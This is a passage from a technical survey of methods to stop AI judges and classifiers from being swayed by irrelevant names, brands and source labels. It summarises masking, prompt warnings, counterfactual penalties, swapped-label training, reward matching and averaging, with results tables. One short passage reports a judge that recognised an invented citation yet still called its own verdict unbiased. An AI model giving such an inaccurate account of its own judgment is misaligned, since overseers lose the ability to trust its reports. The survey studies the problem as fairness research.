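Masking works best when the name is irrelevant to the task, the remaining clues to identity are weak, and the judge doesn't need to check facts about the person or company. Marking an unpublished essay for its writing usually meets all these conditions. If the author's name appears only in the filename, as in Popov's experiment, removing it doesn't change the text. A published paper by a famous scientist is harder to mask, because the judge may recognise the work.

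Whether to hide the names in the Microsoft headline depends on the question. A judge doesn't need names to assess whether the tone is negative. To assess how much the delay will hurt the company, it needs to know the company's size, because one late game matters less to Microsoft than to a small studio. To check whether the report is true, it needs names to look up.

When only one fact about the company matters, the developer can supply that fact instead of the name. "A very large software company" would let the judge weigh the delay without knowing that the company is Microsoft. The description should be as broad as the question allows, since "a software company that makes games consoles" would identify Microsoft.

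The developer should then check both the swap effect and the judge's accuracy. Lopez-Lira and colleagues count masking as valid only if the model still does better than a simple baseline on the masked task. Without that requirement, a judge that gave every masked text the same score would pass, because its scores would show no name effect.

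## Can a judge be told or trained to ignore irrelevant names?

A developer can leave names in the text instead of masking them, and try to change how the judge responds to them. The easiest way is to add an instruction to the prompt.

### Instructions in the prompt

Su and colleagues ran TRUSTSWAP, their test that swaps reliability labels, with two prompts. The neutral prompt only explained the labels. The other added that the evidence decides the verdict and that a label must not change it. The added rule seemed to backfire, because the flip rate rose in 14 of 15 comparisons. For the trained 4B model on real-world claims, it rose from 8.9% to 20.0%.

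But the same prompt also worked against the rule by telling the model to request more evidence "rather than committing to a definitive verdict" if only low-trust sources supported or refuted a claim. A model that follows this advice has to abandon some verdicts when a swap turns every HIGH source into a LOW one. Abstentions made up 18.6 of the 20.0 points. The untrained 8B model followed the advice especially closely. When labels changed from HIGH to LOW, its requests for more evidence rose by 73.6 percentage points with this prompt, compared with 11.7 with the neutral one.

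The advice gives no reason to switch between "supports" and "refutes", so these reversals are a better measure of the rule's effect. They fell in all six comparisons for the 8B models, by up to 1.9 points, but rose in all three for Veri-R1. The rule may therefore have helped the larger models slightly. A proper test would need a prompt that states the rule without the advice.

A simple warning worked better in *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which used 500 pairs of answers to factual questions. The wrong answer in each pair cited made-up studies and institutions, while the correct one was plain. The table shows how often three judges chose the correct answer. The last column shows the results when the judge looked for bias in its own first verdict and then decided again.

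| Judge | No warning | Warning about false authority | Review of its own verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% |

Opus made 106 errors without a warning. Adding the warning corrected 62 of them, while having Opus review its own verdicts corrected only 28. In these reviews, Opus typically stated that the citation was invented and the claim false, but still labelled its verdict unbiased because the answer addressed the question.

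These gains don't show that the judges learned to ignore authority, because the answer with citations was always wrong. A judge that marked down every citation would have scored 100%. Similarly, a warning about famous brands might make a judge favour unknown ones. A test could detect this overcorrection if half of the correct answers carried the citation or the famous name.

*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) tested GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Flash with an ordinary prompt and four increasingly strict instructions to ignore citations and source labels. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-5.5 chose a slightly worse answer with citations over a better one without them 50.5% of the time. Stricter instructions cut this to zero.

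The researchers also included 100 pairs in which both answers reached the correct conclusion, but the answer with citations had a missing or weakened step in its supporting evidence. Two people independently preferred the complete answer in 91 of these pairs. GPT-5.5 chose the complete answer every time without the instruction, but only 2% of the time under the strictest version, which pushed judges towards declaring a tie. Claude's rate fell from 100% to 71.5% at the second-strictest level and 11% at the strictest. When one answer was clearly wrong, the judges still chose the correct one at least 93% of the time, so a developer who tested only obvious errors would have missed the problem.

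Zhao and colleagues avoided most of this loss by splitting the task. A model first turned each answer into a record that left out the citations but kept the conclusion, the reasoning and any gaps in the support. The judge then compared the two records, and the three commercial judges chose the better answer at least 97% of the time. This cost 5.3 to 5.9 times as much as a single call. The model that wrote the records may have done part of the judging, because it noted missing support.

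None of these experiments tested the names of people or brands. Cuccarese's test with shares comes closer. Stock tickers changed Claude's choices despite an instruction to use only the data, though the instruction may still have reduced the effect.

### Penalising different scores for the same text

Retraining can target the difference between two versions of a text directly. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, started with a classifier that gave "Some people are gay" a 98% probability of being toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%. They tried three remedies on a list of 35 words for groups. One replaced every listed word with the same placeholder. Another added copies of the training comments with the words swapped and the labels unchanged. The last added a penalty for scoring a comment and its swapped copy differently:

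$$\sum_x J(f(x), y) + \lambda \sum_x |g(x) - g(x')|$$

Here $J$ is the ordinary loss, $g$ is the score in log-odds, $x'$ is a randomly chosen swapped copy of comment $x$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The two sentences above have log-odds of +3.89 and −3.89, so with $\lambda = 1$ the penalty is 7.8. The classifier can reduce this penalty only by bringing the two scores closer together.

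The table shows the average difference in toxicity probability between a harmless comment and its swapped versions.

| Remedy | Words used in training | Other words for groups |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.140 | 0.091 |
| Placeholder | 0.000 | 0.090 |
| Swapped copies | 0.127 | 0.087 |
| Penalty, $\lambda = 1$ | 0.007 | 0.084 |
| Penalty, $\lambda = 5$ | 0.002 | 0.076 |

The penalty nearly eliminated the difference for words in the training list, and the classifier still ranked toxic comments above harmless ones about as well as before. The penalty constrains scores more directly than ENDEF, which still lets a detector score two copies of a post differently when only the names have changed.

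But the last column shows that the benefit barely extended to words outside the list, which is a problem for applying the method to names. A developer can list most words for groups, but a moderation system will encounter thousands of names, including those of people who become famous after training. Drawing new names at random throughout training might help, but Garg and colleagues did not test this. Either way, the final check should use names the model did not see in training.

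### Training on both labels with the same verdict

Swapped copies barely helped that classifier. Su and colleagues had somewhat more success with them in reinforcement learning, with a method they call trust-swap augmentation. Each training claim that has a HIGH or LOW label appears twice, once with its original labels and once with HIGH and LOW swapped, and the correct verdict stays the same. The added copies include true claims with LOW sources and false claims with HIGH ones, which weakens the original data's link between LOW labels and the verdict "refutes".

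The two versions form separate GRPO groups, so each answer is compared only with other answers to the same version. The reward pushes the model towards the same verdict in both groups. It does not depend on the model's confidence or its requests for more evidence, so these can still change with the labels. The table gives flip rates for the 4B model. The "rule prompt" states the rule and adds the advice.

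| Claims and prompt | Ordinary training | With swapped copies | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-world, neutral | 8.9% | 7.8% | −13% |
| Real-world, rule prompt | 20.0% | 18.5% | −7% |
| Conflicting sources, neutral | 4.4% | 2.9% | −35% |
| Conflicting sources, rule prompt | 8.2% | 6.6% | −20% |
| Scientific, neutral | 3.8% | 3.2% | Not clear |
| Scientific, rule prompt | 10.1% | 10.5% | Not clear |

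Accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly, and the model's confidence still responded to the labels. But in the main setting, only about one in eight flips disappeared, and the drop came entirely from abstentions. Reversals stayed at 1.9%. After ordinary training, the verdicts on 29 claims flipped in at least four of five runs. With swapped copies, 23 of those still flipped in every run, so the method helped mainly with borderline claims.

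The 8B model's flip rate was 15.0% with ordinary training and 14.7% with swapped copies, with no detectable improvement in any of the six settings. Su and colleagues suggest that the 8B model's learning rate may explain this, since it was a quarter of the 4B model's for the same 25 training steps, but they have not tested this.

They also tried rewarding agreement, with a bonus when both versions got the correct verdict and a penalty when the verdicts differed. On its own, this did not reduce flips in the main setting. Combined with swapped copies, it reduced flips slightly more than swapped copies alone on the swap used in training, but it did worse when the labels dropped by only one level, such as from HIGH to MEDIUM. A model can get better at one swap without learning the general rule, so a test should include changes not used in training.

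### Four ways to compare a chatbot's answers

A classifier's scores for two versions of a comment are on the same scale, so a penalty can be calculated directly from the difference between them. Comparing a chatbot's answers to two people is harder, because the answers can differ in wording and still be equally good. Demir and colleagues tested four additions to GRPO for pairs of requests that differ only in a word for race or gender.

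Response matching penalises any difference between the probabilities the model gives to each possible next word under the two requests. This is stricter than necessary, because it also penalises harmless differences, such as "he" instead of "she".

The other three methods compare rewards instead of words. Let $x$ and $x'$ be the two requests, $y$ and $y'$ answers written for each, and $r$ the reward. A simple program, $\tau$, rewrites an answer for the other group, for example by changing "She can call her doctor" to "He can call his doctor". Reward symmetrisation gives each answer the average of its rewards under both requests:

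$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[r(x, y) + r(x', \tau(y))\big]$$

An answer that scores well for only one group loses some of its reward. But an answer with rewards of 10 and 2 averages 6, so it still beats one with rewards of 5 and 5.

Reward expectation matching compares the average reward of all the answers to one request with the average for the other request. It adds a loss of $\frac{1}{2}(\mu - \mu')^2$, where $\mu$ and $\mu'$ are the two averages. But rewards for different requests may not share a scale, so the two averages may not be comparable.

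The transformed version solves this by scoring both sets of answers under the same request:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}[r(x,\tau(y'))]\big)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathbb{E}[r(x',y')] - \mathbb{E}[r(x',\tau(y))]\big)^2$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average. Any points the reward model adds for a particular request now appear on both sides of each subtraction and cancel out. Suppose that the reward model adds three points to every answer for one of two people, a woman and a man. The table shows average rewards in two cases.

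| | Answers equally good, 3 points added for the man | Woman's answers 3 points worse, 3 points added for her |
|---|---|---|
| Her answers, her request | 2 | 5 |
| His answers, his request | 5 | 5 |
| Gap without the transformation | −3 | 0 |
| His answers rewritten for her, her request | 2 | 8 |
| Gap under her request | 0 | −3 |

Without the transformation, training would correct for a nonexistent difference in the first case and miss a real one in the second.

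Demir and colleagues applied each method to the small Qwen model whose answers had come to differ more between groups under ordinary GRPO. All four methods slowed that increase, but none stopped it. AI judges rated how well each model's answers kept the same substance, tone and assumed ability for both groups and avoided needless remarks about race or gender. Ordinary GRPO scored lowest on all four criteria, and the transformed version scored highest overall.

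Response matching did well on multiple-choice and yes-or-no tests but much worse on written answers. The model trained this way gave a fairly ordinary job description when asked about the role of a "male change management executive", but described a job devoted to gender inclusion when asked about a "female change management executive". The answers started out alike and then diverged. Reward symmetrisation led to whole paragraphs of unrequested remarks about race or gender, possibly because such remarks scored well under both requests.

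Matching average rewards across groups could also succeed by making one group's answers worse. The trained models earned about as much reward as models trained with ordinary GRPO on requests that mention no group, but this doesn't rule out worse answers on requests that mention a particular group. The same reward model supplied both the training signal and this measure of quality.

The methods would need more work before they could handle names. The program that rewrites answers swaps words such as "mother" and "father", but not names. Replacing Nike with Adidas in a recommendation would also require changing the shoe models and perhaps the prices. A language model could do this, but it would have to rewrite every sampled answer during training, and it might introduce other differences.

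Editing a reward model takes less compute than retraining it. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao et al., 2026) adjusted only the weights that turn a reward model's final internal state into a score. Across five reward models, this raised accuracy by an average of 7 to 18 percentage points on three tests of bias towards superficial features. The edits covered features such as length, confidence and sycophancy, but not names.

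### Averaging over several names

A developer who uses another company's judge usually can't retrain it, but can score each text under several names and average the results. *CAFP* (2026) does this for predictions that depend on a personal attribute with two values, $a$ and $1 - a$:

$$\hat f(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(f(x, a) + f(x, 1-a)\big)$$

Averaging the scores gives the same result whoever is named. If a moderation system averaged the toxicity scores of the four singer sentences, each would get 0.78. A site with a threshold of 0.75 would then hide all four instead of two.

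Every text needs the same set of names, because averaging the original name with three fixed substitutes leaves a quarter of the original name's effect. The choice of set also matters, because the average includes any effect that its names share. A set of celebrities might give a different average from a set of private individuals, which could move many comments across the threshold. *Counterfactual Marginalisation* (2026) lists three options for the same choice with patients' age and sex in medical images: the mix in the test data, equal shares for each group, and the mix in some outside population.

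Averaging also cancels effects that vary from one text to the next, such as Sonnet's reactions to filenames, because it tries different names in the same text. Using $k$ names takes $k$ times as many calls, but a journal that already averages 16 scores to reduce noise could use 16 different names without extra calls. The method fails when a text fits only one person, or when the rest of the text reveals who the person is.

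### Averaging over several judges

A panel of judges helps only if their errors differ. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that the errors of nine judges had an average correlation of 0.391. If $k$ judges have an average correlation of $\rho$, the number of independent judges they are worth is

$$\frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

With the same correlation, a hundred judges would provide only as much evidence as 2.5 independent ones. On 5.1% of the items, all nine judges were wrong, so no form of voting could have corrected those errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten other judges provided as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. Differences in model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate their shared errors.

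Those figures cover errors of all kinds, but Popov's results show the same problem with names. Crediting a rival model family moved the three judges' scores in different directions, so their average would rise by only 0.03 points. Crediting Sergey raised all three scores, so the average would still rise by 0.15 points. Averaging would do even less to correct a bias towards famous brands, since all three models in Chu and Hou's experiment favoured them.

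Shin and Sala (2026), in *VoirDire*, prove that agreement alone can't show whether judges are responding to quality or to a shared irrelevant feature, because in their model either can produce exactly the same pattern of scores. They therefore change only the irrelevant feature, measure how each judge's scores change, and give less weight to judges or combinations of judges whose scores change a lot.

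Shin and Sala tested this on formatting, length and the order of answers, with panels of 11 or 20 small models. On human preferences between chatbot answers, the method's accuracy was 64.6%, compared with 51.7% for a majority vote and 59.6% for the best existing method, though it was not the best on every dataset. Swapping entities could play the same role for names, but they did not try it. The judges would also have to differ in how strongly they react to a name, because a name that adds 0.2 points to every judge's score also adds 0.2 points to any weighted average of those scores.

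### Keeping names that matter

All these methods can make a model ignore a name that should affect its verdict. Averaging does this by design, because it gives "He is like Hitler" and "He is like Gandhi" the same score.

In Garg and colleagues' experiment, the classifier with the strongest penalty missed 83 toxic comments that the original had caught. Of these, 27 were toxic because of the particular group they mentioned, as with "That's so gay", which is an insult in a way that "That's so straight" is not. The researchers had tried to prevent this by applying the penalty only to harmless comments. But the classifier learned to treat the words for groups as nearly interchangeable, so its scores for toxic comments also stopped depending on the group.

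Demir and colleagues had more success at separating requests where the group should matter from those where it shouldn't. In a second experiment, they trained on both kinds but applied their methods only to requests that should get the same answer for each group. On requests where the group should matter, AI judges' ratings fell under ordinary GRPO but stayed close to the starting model's under both methods. However, the model trained with the transformed method answered fewer multiple-choice questions correctly when the right answer required treating the groups differently. The gap between groups in yes-or-no decisions was also as large as under ordinary GRPO.

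A test set therefore needs pairs where the verdict should stay the same when the names are swapped, and pairs where it should change. For a judge of washing machines, the first kind could include full durability results, so swapping the brands should make no difference. The second could give only price and colour, so a manufacturer's repair record should still count. The test set should also include pairs from the same brand that differ moderately in quality, to catch a judge that has started calling everything a tie.

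Evaluations should report results separately for pairs that should get the same answer and pairs that should not. Demir and colleagues' dataset has 1,737 pairs of the first kind and 379 of the second. If retraining raised accuracy by 5 percentage points on the first group and lowered it by 20 on the second, the model would get 87 more pairs right in the first and 76 more wrong in the second. Its overall score would rise, even though it had become much worse at using names when they matter.
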